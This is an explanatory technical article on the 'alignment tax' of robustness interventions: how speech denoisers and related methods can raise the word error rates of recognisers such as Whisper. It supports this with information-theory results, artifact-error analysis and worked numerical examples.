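# The alignment tax of robustness interventions: why denoising and enhancement can degrade a model's general capabilities

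## What the alignment tax of a robustness intervention is

A robustness intervention is any change to a model's input, internal activations or training that is meant to maintain its performance under a specified disturbance, such as background noise in a recording or small changes that an attacker makes to an image. The intervention's alignment tax is the performance the model loses elsewhere as a result. A simple example of an intervention going wrong comes from speech recognition. Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, ran 824 noisy English recordings through SAM-Audio, a large sound-separation model, which brought them measurably closer to clean recordings of the same speech. But when they transcribed both versions with the base-size model of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, the word error rate rose from 10.53% on the noisy originals to 21.66%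 on the cleaned audio.

### Noise, word errors and models that listen

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. Current recognisers are large neural networks whose training data already contain a lot of noise. Whisper, for example, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, much of it ordinary web recordings.

Engineers state how noisy a recording is by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

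$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the speech has ten times the power of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Researchers disagree widely about what counts as severe noise. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri et al., 2025), which uses mock medical consultations, calls 10 dB severe. Tests of audio language models often use −10 dB, where the noise is a hundred times stronger relative to the speech than at 10 dB.

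Islam and colleagues used a related measure, peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the signal's peak power with the power of the difference between a recording and its clean reference. SAM-Audio raised the ratio from 32.28 to 35.99 dB on average and improved it for about 72% of the recordings. They note that a higher ratio does not by itself show that the result sounds better to a human listener.

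Word error rate (WER) compares the machine's transcript with a reference transcript. It counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If the reference is "take two tablets after dinner" and the output is "take too tablets dinner now", there is one error of each type in five words, so the WER is 60%. The number of insertions is unlimited, so the rate can exceed 100%. The largest Whisper model had a WER of 118.95% on those same 824 English recordings before any denoising. This is strange, because a much smaller Whisper model made about one error in ten words. The high rate probably reflects a decoding failure more than the noise, so the base-size figures are safer evidence.

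A recogniser does one job, while a large audio language model (LALM) answers questions about any kind of recording, such as what a speaker meant, which instrument is playing, or whether a siren went past. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, describe its three parts. An acoustic encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, a projector maps those into the space where a language model represents words, and the language model writes the answer. The lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer inside the network are its activations. Researchers usually grade a LALM by accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Denoising can harm more of a LALM's abilities than a recogniser's, because a denoiser built for speech will treat a barking dog as noise even when the question is about the dog.

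### Where an intervention acts

An intervention can change the recording before the model receives it, the activations while the model runs, or the weights, which are the numbers learned during training.

A front end is a separate step that alters the recording and leaves the model unchanged. Most front ends for speech are denoisers, which estimate clean speech from a noisy recording. Denoising is the most common form of speech enhancement. Chondhekar and colleagues tested a denoiser called MetricGAN+. It cuts the recording into short slices, measures the strength of each frequency in each slice, multiplies each value by a factor that a neural network computes, and rebuilds the waveform from the result. Its developers trained the network to score well on PESQ and STOI, two formulas that predict how good and how intelligible speech will sound to people and don't involve a speech recogniser.

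Feature-level suppression removes or shrinks chosen directions in the model's activations and leaves the recording unchanged. *SEE* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) records a LALM's activations on a set of clean requests and, separately, on a set of pure noises. It then looks for directions along which noise produces strong activity and that are nearly at right angles to the main directions for clean requests. For each new recording, it subtracts the part of the activations that lies along those noise directions, and the model continues from the result without retraining.

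Training a model against a disturbance changes its weights. In the simplest version, engineers mix traffic or crowd noise into the training recordings, leave the correct answers unchanged, and train the model on the result.

These routes carry different risks. An operator can switch off a front end or feature-level suppression for a quiet recording, and the model then behaves exactly as it did before. New weights apply to every input, including quiet recordings, unless the operator keeps a copy of the old model and a way to choose between the two.

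Knowing where an intervention acts is not enough to tell whether it will help. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (Chou, Foley and colleagues, 2026) tested off-the-shelf denoisers on speech recorded inside MRI scanners, which are extremely loud. Two of these, RE-USE and Denoiser, are both front ends, and neither was tuned to scanner noise. Across 15 pairings of a speech collection with a recogniser, RE-USE lowered the WER in 11, while Denoiser raised it in 13. These are counts of point estimates, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. Whether denoising helps or hurts recognition therefore depends at least partly on which denoiser is used.

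### Where the phrase comes from

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people want. Wiktionary's earliest citation for *alignment tax* is a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The worry was that a system that reliably tries to do what its users want might be less competent.

Two papers then measured this tax. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before a language model's input and tested whether the model could still write Python code. Small models got worse at it, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved, and the paper discusses these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On a separate word-prediction test,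 the sample conversations slightly lowered accuracy at every model size.

The best-known example of an alignment tax comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human ratings of its answers to produce InstructGPT, and found that scores fell on reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax". Mixing some of the original training text back in removed most of the drop without making human raters like the answers less. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) raises the practical concern that fewer developers will adopt a safety technique if it makes a model worse at tasks people care about.

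By 2026 the phrase was also being applied to robustness. *EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method of training a LALM against noise does not incur a "clean-audio alignment tax" on the model tested for one. The basic idea is the same, in that improving a model in one respect makes it worse in another, but the improvement is different. In InstructGPT it was agreement with the preferences of a particular group of raters, which Ouyang and colleagues declined to equate with "human values". In the audio work it is accuracy on noisy recordings, and the loss is only one of capability. "Robustness tax" would be a plainer name, since coping with traffic noise does not make a recogniser better aligned with anyone's values. OpenAI's point about adoption still applies, because few people will install a noise filter that spoils their good recordings.

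### The three losses

Let $A_0$ be the model's accuracy without the intervention and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, on the same test items. Then:

$$\text{clean-input loss} = A_0(\text{clean}) - A_1(\text{clean})$$

$$\text{gain} = A_1(\text{disturbed}) - A_0(\text{disturbed})$$

$$\text{other-task loss} = A_0(\text{other}) - A_1(\text{other})$$

"Disturbed" means inputs with the disturbance that the intervention targets. "Other" means any task or disturbance outside that target, such as questions about music, or echo when the target was traffic noise. An intervention has an other-task loss on echo only if it lowers accuracy there, not if it merely fails to help. Either loss can be negative, which Askell and colleagues call a "bonus".

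When the gain is negative, the intervention has lowered accuracy on the disturbance it was supposed to handle. This is called a failed gain. Strictly speaking, it is not a tax, because the developer gets no added robustness in return. It should still be considered alongside the tax, since the same mechanisms can produce both and the same experiments reveal both.

For error rates, where lower is better, the subtractions are reversed. On the medical recordings of Chondhekar and colleagues, with background noise at 10 dB, Whisper's error rate (a version of WER that treats "5 mg" and "five milligrams" as the same) rose from 8.82% on the noisy audio to 25.83% after MetricGAN+, a gain of −17.0 points. On the original recordings, with no noise added, the denoiser raised the error rates of all four recognisers they tested, giving clean-input losses of between 1.32 and 3.19 points. Transcription was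 the only task, so the other-task loss is unknown. In the SAM-Audio experiment, Islam and colleagues compared noisy recordings with denoised ones but reported no transcription of clean speech, so the experiment shows that denoising failed to help but doesn't measure the tax.

The three quantities can vary independently. In the following invented example, a LALM answers 90% of questions correctly on clean speech, 60% on noisy speech and 70% on music, and engineers try eight interventions against noise in speech.

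| Intervention | Clean speech after | Noisy speech after | Music after | Clean-input loss | Gain | Other-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 71 | 70 | 0 | +11 | 0 |
| B | 86 | 72 | 70 | 4 | +12 | 0 |
| C | 91 | 68 | 58 | −1 | +8 | 12 |
| D | 87 | 66 | 64 | 3 | +6 | 6 |
| E | 90 | 54 | 70 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| F | 84 | 43 | 71 | 6 | −17 | −1 |
| G | 90 | 57 | 61 | 0 | −3 | 9 |
| H | 85 | 51 | 59 | 5 | −9 | 11 |

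Only A causes no problems. C is the dangerous one because a team that tests only speech would see improvement on both of its tests, ship it, and learn of the twelve points lost on music later, through user complaints. E would pass any check that uses only clean speech and music. B is a trade-off that makes sense only if the share of noisy recordings in the model's input is above a threshold called the break-even share.

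### Compute cost and overfitting

The phrase has an older, broader meaning in AI safety. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page includes extra developer time and extra computing alongside lost performance. Jan Leike's blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. Only the performance tax corresponds to the losses described above. A denoiser that leaves every answer unchanged uses computing time but imposes no tax in this narrower sense. Chou and colleagues similarly note that when a front end fails to improve recognition, the result is not harmful in itself, but the computation is wasted.

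Leike also proposes converting lost performance into extra computation. If a model recovers its old score by producing two answers and keeping the better one, it needs twice the computation, and the tax is 100%. This works for a language model whose abilities are intact but harder to bring out. It works much less well for a front end, because once a denoiser has removed the sound of the dog from the recording, the model can only guess about the dog, however many answers it produces.

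An alignment tax is different from overfitting. A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training examples, so it scores better on those examples than on new ones of the same kind. A tax can occur without this gap. Suppose engineers train a speech recogniser on recordings made in traffic, and it improves as much on new traffic recordings as on the old ones but gets worse in quiet rooms. It has learned what it was trained to do, but the training left out quiet speech. More traffic recordings would cure overfitting but wouldn't improve performance in quiet rooms. Adding quiet speech to the training data might, and Ouyang and colleagues used a remedy of that sort.

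A front end leaves the recogniser's weights unchanged, so any new overfitting must be in the denoiser. The version of MetricGAN+ in the medical study was trained on a standard collection of read speech, and some of its harm on mock consultations in Indian English may come from unfamiliar voices and noises. Measuring how much would require running the same recognisers on recordings like those the denoiser was trained on. The subtraction gives only the size of the loss, which cannot by itself identify the cause.

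## Why a cleaner signal can carry less of what a task needs

A denoiser works only from the recording it receives and what it learned in training about speech in general. It can delete or rearrange parts of the recording, but it can't add information about what the speaker said on that occasion. Information theorists call this limit the data processing inequality, and it helps explain how a recording can become closer to clean speech but harder to transcribe.

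### The data-processing inequality

Let $S$ be the label that a model should recover, such as the word someone spoke. Let $Y$ be the noisy recording and $f$ any processing of it. The mutual information $I(S;Y)$ is the number of bits by which seeing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $S$. It is zero if the recording has nothing to do with the word, and one bit if the recording settles an even choice between two words. The data-processing inequality is:

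$$I(S; f(Y)) \le I(S; Y)$$

The only condition is that $f$ has no access to $S$ except through $Y$. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) point out in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that a denoiser trained beforehand on other data still meets this condition. Training on thousands of hours of clean speech teaches the denoiser what speech is usually like, but an ideal recogniser would already account for that. A front end that also used a video of the speaker's lips would not meet the condition, because the video is not part of $Y$.

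The same holds for error rates. Let $g$ be the best possible classifier for the processed recording. Applying $f$ and then $g$ is one way to classify the original recording, so the best classifier for the original makes no more errors than $g$ does on the processed one. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) concludes that there is "no benefit in pre-processing the data". This is true of an ideal classifier, which always picks the most probable label given the true probabilities.

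Processing can be harmless even to an ideal classifier. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) gives the condition for two labels, which is that the processing must never produce the same output from two recordings that the ideal classifier would label differently. Recordings that leave the classifier undecided don't matter. For example, reducing a recording to the word "yes" or "no" discards the voice, the room and the traffic, but does no harm if the task is to identify which word the speaker said. If the task is to detect whether a dog barked, $S$ is different, and the same processing removes the information needed to answer.

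### A signal with one coefficient that matters

In a simple example, a signal consists of 100 numbers, or coefficients. Ninety-nine are zero, and the other is +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the label, with equal probability. The classifier is set to read that coefficient. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is added to all 100.

The expected squared error of the noisy signal is 100 × 0.25² = 6.25. The classifier uses the sign of the label's coefficient, so it is wrong only when noise flips that sign. That requires noise of at least two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

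A denoiser now sets every coefficient smaller than 1 in size to zero. The 99 empty coefficients almost always become exactly zero, and together they contribute less than 0.01 to the squared error. The label's coefficient usually becomes zero as well, which adds about 0.25, for a total of 0.26. It stays nonzero only when noise pushes it outwards by at least two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. In the other 97.7% of cases the classifier receives a zero and must guess, so its accuracy is 0.023 + 0.977 × 0.5, or 51.1%. The sign of the coefficient carried 0.84 bits about the label before denoising, while the whole signal carries about 0.02 bits afterwards.

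| Processing | Expected squared error | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 97.7% |
| Set every coefficient smaller than 1 to zero | 0.26 | 51.1% |
| Set only the 99 empty coefficients to zero | 0.06 | 97.7% |

Squared error weights all coefficients equally, and 99% of the noise is in coefficients unrelated to the label. The signal-to-noise ratio is −14 dB over the whole signal but +6 dB on the one coefficient relevant to the label. The last row of the table shows that low squared error and high accuracy are compatible here. But both denoisers remove more than 95% of the squared error, so it hardly distinguishes the one that preserves the information about the label from the one that doesn't.

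Denoising can also make medical images less useful for detection. In *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach*, Yu, Rahman and Jha (2022) simulated SPECT scans, which map a radioactive tracer in the body. They trained a neural network to make scans with a fifth of the usual radiation counts resemble normal ones. This cut the root-mean-square error from 0.0562 to 0.0302. They then tested how well a mathematical stand-in for a human reader could tell scans with a bright spot from scans without one. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random scan with a spot above a random scan without one, so guessing would score 0.5. Denoising lowered the score from 0.805 to 0.665, and didn't improve it for any of the 20 combinations of spot size and brightness.

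Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, came closer to testing an ideal classifier, because one of their simulated readers was a neural network built to approximate the best possible reader. Their denoisers cut the root-mean-square error from 75 to between 11 and 13, but detection got worse for that reader too. Deeper denoisers had lower error but worsened detection more. With a simpler linear reader, detection worsened most for small spots and did not worsen by a statistically significant amount for the largest. They attribute this to training on squared error, which weights every pixel equally, so a small spot has little effect on the total error.

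Li and colleagues also tracked where a denoiser with 15 purely linear layers lost the information. The linear reader scored 0.638 on both the noisy images and the output of the intermediate layers. Its score dropped to 0.616 only at the last layer, where the network merges 32 parallel versions of the image into one. All these images were simulated, so the numbers don't apply to speech, but they show that trained denoisers, as well as invented ones, can discard what a task needs while their error scores improve.

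### Why a real recogniser can still gain

No real recogniser is ideal, so a front end can help a fixed recogniser by bringing the recording closer to the kind it learned from. Similarly, a translated letter contains no more information than the original, and usually a little less, but it is more useful to someone who can't read the original language.

Liu and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand. The clean signal is a single number, drawn with probability 0.7 from a bell curve centred on −1 and with probability 0.3 from one centred on +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is then added, and the denoiser multiplies the result by a constant. The classifier is fixed and uses the best boundary between the two classes for clean signals, which is 0.42. The best boundary for noisy signals is 0.85, so the classifier's boundary is too low for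 them. Multiplying the noisy signals by 0.5 moves their best boundary from 0.85 to 0.42, which corrects the mismatch exactly.

| Noisy signal multiplied by | Expected squared error | Errors of the fixed classifier | Errors of the best classifier for that signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no denoising) | 1.00 | 21.2% | 20.4% |
| 0.81 | 0.73 | 20.9% | 20.4% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 20.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 20.4% | 20.4% |

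All of these denoisers help the fixed classifier, but none help the best classifier, because multiplication is reversible and the best classifier can move its boundary instead.

Liyanaarachchi, Akkoc and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Perception Constraint in Task-Aware Compression*, proved a general version. Let $e$ be a fixed classifier's error rate on processed inputs, $e^*$ the lowest rate that any classifier could reach on the unprocessed ones, and $e_0$ the fixed classifier's rate on data that it handles well. Then:

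$$e^* \le e \le e^* + C e_0 + \sum_i P_i \, d_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of inputs to which the ideal classifier would give label $i$, and $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the processed inputs with that label and familiar data with the same label. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The constant $C$ corrects for differences in how common each label is in the two sets. A front end that reduces $d_i$ therefore lowers the upper bound on the error rate, but may not lower the error rate itself.

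The match has to hold for each label, not just for the output as a whole. Suppose a front end turns every noisy "yes" into a clean "no" and every noisy "no" into a clean "yes". If the two words are equally common, its output as a whole is indistinguishable from clean speech, but the recogniser gets every word wrong. In practice, any real denoiser's output is also likely to differ detectably from clean recordings, so $d_i$ will often be close to 1, which makes the bound too high to be informative.

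Turgeman and Tirer prove that processing can help even when the training and test data have the same noise, so familiarity isn't the only source of gain. They studied a classifier that assigns points in many dimensions to the nearer of two class averages. It estimates those averages from a finite number of examples, and noise in every dimension makes the estimates less accurate. Their processing removes dimensions that don't separate the classes. By their formula, when the class averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart and there are 5,000 training examples of each class, cutting 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 lowers the error rate from 26.0% to 24.5%. An ideal classifier would have an error rate of 22.7%. The gain is positive for any finite number of examples and approaches zero as the number grows. When they denoised noisy photographs, an image classifier's gain rose and then fell as they added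 training data.

Turgeman and Tirer trained their classifiers from scratch on the processed data, whereas a front end leaves the recogniser unchanged, so their result doesn't apply directly to front ends. Still, it suggests that denoising should help less when a recogniser has already learned from a lot of noisy speech, as Whisper has. A weak model has more to gain from denoising. In Li and colleagues' study, denoising made a shallow network better at finding spots but made the near-ideal reader worse.

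### The classification-distortion-perception tradeoff

In the bell-curve example, a multiplier of 0.50 is best for the fixed classifier, while 0.67 gives the lowest squared error. *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds that 0.81 makes the overall distribution of the output most like that of clean signals. A designer who can choose only one multiplier has to decide which of these three goals to favour.

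Liu and colleagues formalized this as a theorem about three quantities. The clean signal is $X$, the degraded signal is $Y$, and the restored signal is $\hat{X}$.

- Distortion is the average difference between each restored signal and its own clean original, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})]$. Squared error is one choice of $\Delta$.
- Perceptual difference is the distance $d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$ between the distributions of clean and restored signals. It is small when the restored signals as a group look natural, even if individual ones are wrong.
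- Classification error rate, $\varepsilon(\hat{X} \mid c_0)$, is the share of restored signals that a fixed classifier $c_0$ labels wrongly.

They then define $C(D,P)$ as the lowest error rate that any restoration method can reach while keeping distortion at or below $D$ and perceptual difference at or below $P$:

$$C(D,P) = \min \{\, \varepsilon(\hat{X} \mid c_0) : \text{distortion} \le D \text{ and perceptual difference} \le P \,\}$$

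The theorem is that $C$ never rises when $D$ or $P$ increases, and that it is convex, meaning that its value at the average of two pairs of limits is at most the average of its values at those pairs. It never rises because loosening a limit adds restoration methods to choose from and removes none, so the best one can't get worse. To prove convexity, we can toss a coin for each signal to choose between the best methods under two different pairs of limits. The distortion and error rate of this mixture are exact averages of the two methods' values, and its perceptual difference is at most the average. The mixture therefore satisfies the averaged limits, and the best method under those limits must do at least as well.

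The assumptions are fairly mild. There are two classes, restoration methods may use randomness, and $d$ must itself be convex in the distribution of restored signals, as most common measures are. Any measure of distortion will do. Convexity means that where there is a tradeoff, it is steepest at low distortion. A denoiser's last small gain in fidelity can therefore add more recognition errors than any earlier gain of the same size.

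In the other version of the theorem, the classifier is the best possible one for each restored signal. Here Liu and colleagues prove only that the error rate never rises as the limits loosen. The coin-toss argument fails because a single classifier has to handle both methods' outputs without knowing which method produced a given signal, which can be harder than handling either method's outputs alone. They regard this version as less useful in practice, because anyone who knew enough about the noise to build the best classifier could apply it to $Y$ directly and skip the restoration.

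Liu and colleagues say their result proves that the three quantities cannot all be minimal at once. The theorem does not establish this, because the curve it describes never rises and is convex, and a flat line fits that description too. In the bell-curve example, the best classifier's error rate is 20.4% for every multiplier in the table, so there is no tradeoff. Wang and colleagues note that when there is no noise, leaving the signal alone is best for all three quantities. Whether the quantities conflict depends on the noise, the classifier and the available restoration methods.

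Experiments by Liu and colleagues provide evidence of a conflict in practice. They trained networks to restore noisy or low-resolution images of handwritten digits, giving different weights to squared error, naturalness and the error of a classifier trained on clean digits. Better classification came with higher distortion and less natural images. They advise training the restoration method directly on classification error when the kind of noise is unknown. This is sensible for a system with one task, but it would tune the front end to one $S$ and would not protect any other.

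According to *A Theory of Universal Rate-Distortion-Classification Representations for Lossy Compression* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose, 2025), a compression system can classify as well as possible with at most twice the minimum squared error, an increase of 3 dB. In such a system, an encoder turns a clean signal into a message with a limited number of bits, and a decoder rebuilds the signal. The paper measures classification by how much uncertainty about the label remains. The decoder with the lowest squared error outputs the average of all the signals that fit the message, weighted by their probability. The proof replaces this average with a random draw from those signals. The true signal and the draw have the same expected squared distance from the average and vary independently, so the expected squared error exactly doubles.

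The proof also assumes that the random draw classifies as well as anything could with that number of bits, which isn't always true. Suppose a signal has a small coefficient of ±0.1, which carries the label, and an independent large one of ±10, and the message is a single bit. Using the bit for the large coefficient gives a squared error of 0.01. Drawing the small one at random doubles the error to 0.02, but gets the label right only half the time. Getting the label right every time requires using the bit for the small coefficient, which raises the squared error to 100. So the factor of two holds only when the assumption does. Even then, it limits how much fidelity a system built for classification loses, but not how much accuracy a system built for fidelity loses.

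### Possible losses and actual ones

None of these results gives the size of the loss for a particular denoiser and model. The data-processing inequality rules out a gain in information, but it allows any loss from none to all of it. Calculating the loss would require the joint probabilities of labels and recordings before and after processing, which nobody has for real speech. The inequality also covers only changes to the input. Training a model against a disturbance changes the model itself, and the theory of adversarial training gives separate reasons why that can harm performance.

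Errors can rise after denoising even if no information has been lost. When SAM-Audio doubled Whisper's word error rate in the experiment by Islam and colleagues, it may have erased parts of words, or it may have kept them in a form that Whisper transcribes poorly, for instance by adding distortions known as artifact errors. Retraining the recogniser could help to separate these explanations. If a recogniser trained on denoised recordings does as well as one trained on the noisy originals, the denoiser kept most of what transcription needs, and the errors came from a mismatch with the old recogniser. If it does worse, lost information is the more likely explanation, though poor training could produce the same result.

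## How speech enhancement creates errors that recognisers handle badly

Many single-microphone denoisers work by masking, which turns each frequency up or down from moment to moment. This removes noise, but it also alters the recording in ways that background noise never does. A recogniser trained on noisy speech has been exposed to many examples of background noise but few or no examples of these alterations.

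### How a masking denoiser works

A masking denoiser such as MetricGAN+ works in four steps:

1. The short-time Fourier transform cuts the recording into overlapping frames and gives each frequency in each frame, or cell, a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the wave's position in its cycle).
2. A neural network computes a multiplier for each cell, usually between 0 and 1. Together these are the mask.
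3. The denoiser multiplies each magnitude by its mask value and keeps the phase of the noisy recording.
4. The inverse transform turns the frames back into sound and adds them together where they overlap.

Frames typically last 25 to 128 ms and start 10 to 32 ms apart, according to Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues (2020), in *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition*. To train the network, engineers need a correct mask to compare its output with. Shao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CleanMel*, describe a popular choice called the ratio mask:

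$$M = \min\left(\sqrt{\frac{X}{Y}},\ 1\right)$$

Here $X$ is the power of the clean speech in a cell and $Y$ is the power of the noisy recording in the same cell. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the network's mask and this one.

Even a perfect mask leaves an error if the phase is wrong. Suppose that in one cell the speech has magnitude 3, the noise has magnitude 4, and the two are a quarter of a cycle apart. Their sum has magnitude 5, so the correct mask value is 0.6, which restores the magnitude to 3. But the phase is still off by 53 degrees, so the difference between the restored wave and the clean one has magnitude 2.7, almost as large as the speech. Some newer denoisers also estimate the phase, or work on the waveform directly.

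The training target also affects which errors an enhancer makes. Squared error gives little weight to faint consonants, as it did to small spots in the medical scans. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues note that PESQ and STOI, the scores MetricGAN+ was trained to raise, correlate only moderately with recognition accuracy. Neither target penalises an error that affects only a recogniser.

### Noise error and artifact error

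Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How bad are artifacts?*, proposed a way to find out which of a denoiser's errors do the damage. Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Processing Distortions*, extended it to more conditions. Both papers treat a recording as a long vector with one number per sample. The noisy recording $y$ is the sum of the speech $s$ and the noise $n$, and they split the enhanced signal $\hat{s}$ into three parts:

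$$\hat{s} = s_{\text{target}} + e_{\text{noise}} + e_{\text{artif}}$$

$$s_{\text{target}} = P_s \hat{s}, \qquad e_{\text{noise}} = P_{s,n}\hat{s} - P_s\hat{s}, \qquad e_{\text{artif}} = \hat{s} - P_{s,n}\hat{s}$$

The projection $P_s$ gives the scaled copy of the clean speech that is closest to $\hat{s}$. $P_{s,n}$ gives the closest mixture of the speech and the noise, in any proportions. The artifact error is what remains of $\hat{s}$ after subtracting this mixture.

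For example, a recording might have only four samples, with noise in all four and speech in the first two. The denoiser leaves the first two unchanged and silences the last two.

| Signal | Samples | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Noise | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 |
| Noisy recording | 3, 1, 1, −1 | 12 |
| Enhanced signal | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Target part | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Noise error | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1 |
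| Artifact error | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The denoiser has halved the total error, from 4 to 2. But the noise now stops abruptly halfway through, which no steady mixture of speech and noise would do. The decomposition therefore splits the remaining error into half-strength noise and an artifact that reinforces the noise in the first half and cancels it in the second. Artifacts come from gains that change over time, so if the denoiser had halved all four samples instead, the recording would only be quieter and there would be no artifact error.

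Artifact error includes missing speech as well as strange added sounds. If the denoiser also silenced the second sample, which contains half of the speech, the artifact error would rise from 1 to 2.25.

Three ratios, all in decibels, describe the result. The signal-to-noise ratio now compares the target part with the noise error. The signal-to-distortion ratio compares the target part with both errors together. The signal-to-artifact ratio is

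$$\mathrm{SAR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|s_{\text{target}} + e_{\text{noise}}\|^2}{\|e_{\text{artif}}\|^2}$$

In the example, denoising raises the signal-to-distortion ratio from 3.0 to 6.0 dB and leaves a signal-to-artifact ratio of 9.5 dB.

Iwamoto and colleagues hypothesised that artifact error harms recognition more than noise error. Leftover noise resembles the noisy speech in a recogniser's training data, while artifacts are very diverse and rarely appear there.

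### Scaling each error separately

To test this, they changed the size of one error at a time and transcribed the result:

$$\hat{s}_\omega = s_{\text{target}} + \omega_{\text{noise}}\, e_{\text{noise}} + \omega_{\text{artif}}\, e_{\text{artif}}$$

They call this direct scaling analysis. It needs the clean speech and the noise as separate signals, so it works only on simulated recordings. The researchers mixed recordings of people reading newspaper sentences with noise from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and street junctions, and added simulated room echo. They used 30,000 mixtures with signal-to-noise ratios between 0 and 10 dB for training, and 5,000 at 0 dB for testing. The enhancer was a version of Conv-TasNet, which uses a learned transform instead of the Fourier transform. The recogniser was an older design that combines a neural network with a statistical model of sound sequences,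 and it had been trained on unenhanced speech with noise and echo.

Reducing the artifact error cut the word error rate sharply, but reducing the noise error made little difference. Ochiai and colleagues found the same pattern when they added a second, quieter talker to the recordings.

The average ratios imply that the artifact error in the enhanced recordings had about four times the power of the noise error. Halving the artifact error therefore removed about four times as much error as halving the noise error, which makes the comparison uneven. The following results from Ochiai and colleagues avoid this problem. The three ratios are for the simulated test. The real recordings are 1,320 sentences that people spoke in the same four kinds of place.

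| Input to the recogniser | Signal-to-distortion (dB) | Signal-to-noise (dB) | Signal-to-artifact (dB) | WER, simulated | WER, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | – | – | – | 4.4% | – |
| Noisy recording | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 15.9% | 28.7% |
| Enhanced, trained on signal-to-noise ratio | 10.5 | 17.7 | 11.6 | 16.6% | 31.7% |
| Same, with observation adding | 6.3 | 6.8 | 16.7 | 13.0% | 22.5% |
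| Enhanced, trained on signal-to-distortion ratio | 12.0 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 14.8% | 30.8% |
| Enhanced, trained on artifact-boosted loss | 11.3 | 13.1 | 16.7 | 13.0% | 22.3% |

In the noisy recordings, the noise was as strong as the speech, and the WER was 15.9%. After the first kind of enhancement, the artifact error had only about a fourteenth of the power of the speech and a little noise remained, but the WER rose to 16.6%. Artifacts therefore harm this recogniser far more than noise of the same power.

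### Observation adding

If artifacts are the main problem, it may help to mix some of the noisy recording back in. This is observation adding:

$$\bar{s} = (1-\omega)\,\hat{s} + \omega\, y, \qquad 0 < \omega < 1$$

Engineers had long added some of the original noisy recording back to denoised speech to make it sound less unnatural. Ochiai and colleagues prove that this also raises the signal-to-artifact ratio whenever the inner product $\langle \hat{s}, y\rangle$ of the denoised signal $\hat{s}$ and the noisy recording $y$ is positive. To compute the inner product, we multiply the two signals sample by sample and add the results.

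The proof is short. Write $P$ for $P_{s,n}$. The noisy recording is itself a mixture of speech and noise, so $Py = y$ and it adds no artifact error. Blending therefore shrinks the artifact error by a factor of $1-\omega$, and the rest of the signal becomes $(1-\omega)P\hat{s} + \omega y$. Dividing the new power ratio by the old one gives

$$\frac{\|(1-\omega)P\hat{s} + \omega y\|^2}{(1-\omega)^2\|P\hat{s}\|^2} = 1 + \frac{\omega^2\|y\|^2 + 2\omega(1-\omega)\langle \hat{s}, y\rangle}{(1-\omega)^2\|P\hat{s}\|^2}$$

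The right-hand side uses $\langle P\hat{s}, y\rangle = \langle \hat{s}, Py\rangle = \langle \hat{s}, y\rangle$. If the inner product is positive, so is the fraction, which means the ratio has risen. The fraction also grows with $\omega$, so adding more of the noisy recording raises the ratio further.

Even a random signal would meet this condition half the time, and a denoiser that keeps most of the speech should almost always meet it. In the experiment, the ratio rose for every recording.

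Blending reduces artifacts but adds noise. In the four-sample example, the inner product is 10, and blending with $\omega = 0.5$ gives 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5. The sum of squares of the artifact error falls from 1 to 0.25, while that of the noise error rises from 1 to 2.25. The signal-to-artifact ratio improves from 9.5 to 16.1 dB, but the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 9.0 to 5.5 dB. The signal-to-distortion ratio also falls, from 6.0 to 5.1 dB, so the blend is further from clean speech than the denoiser's output was.

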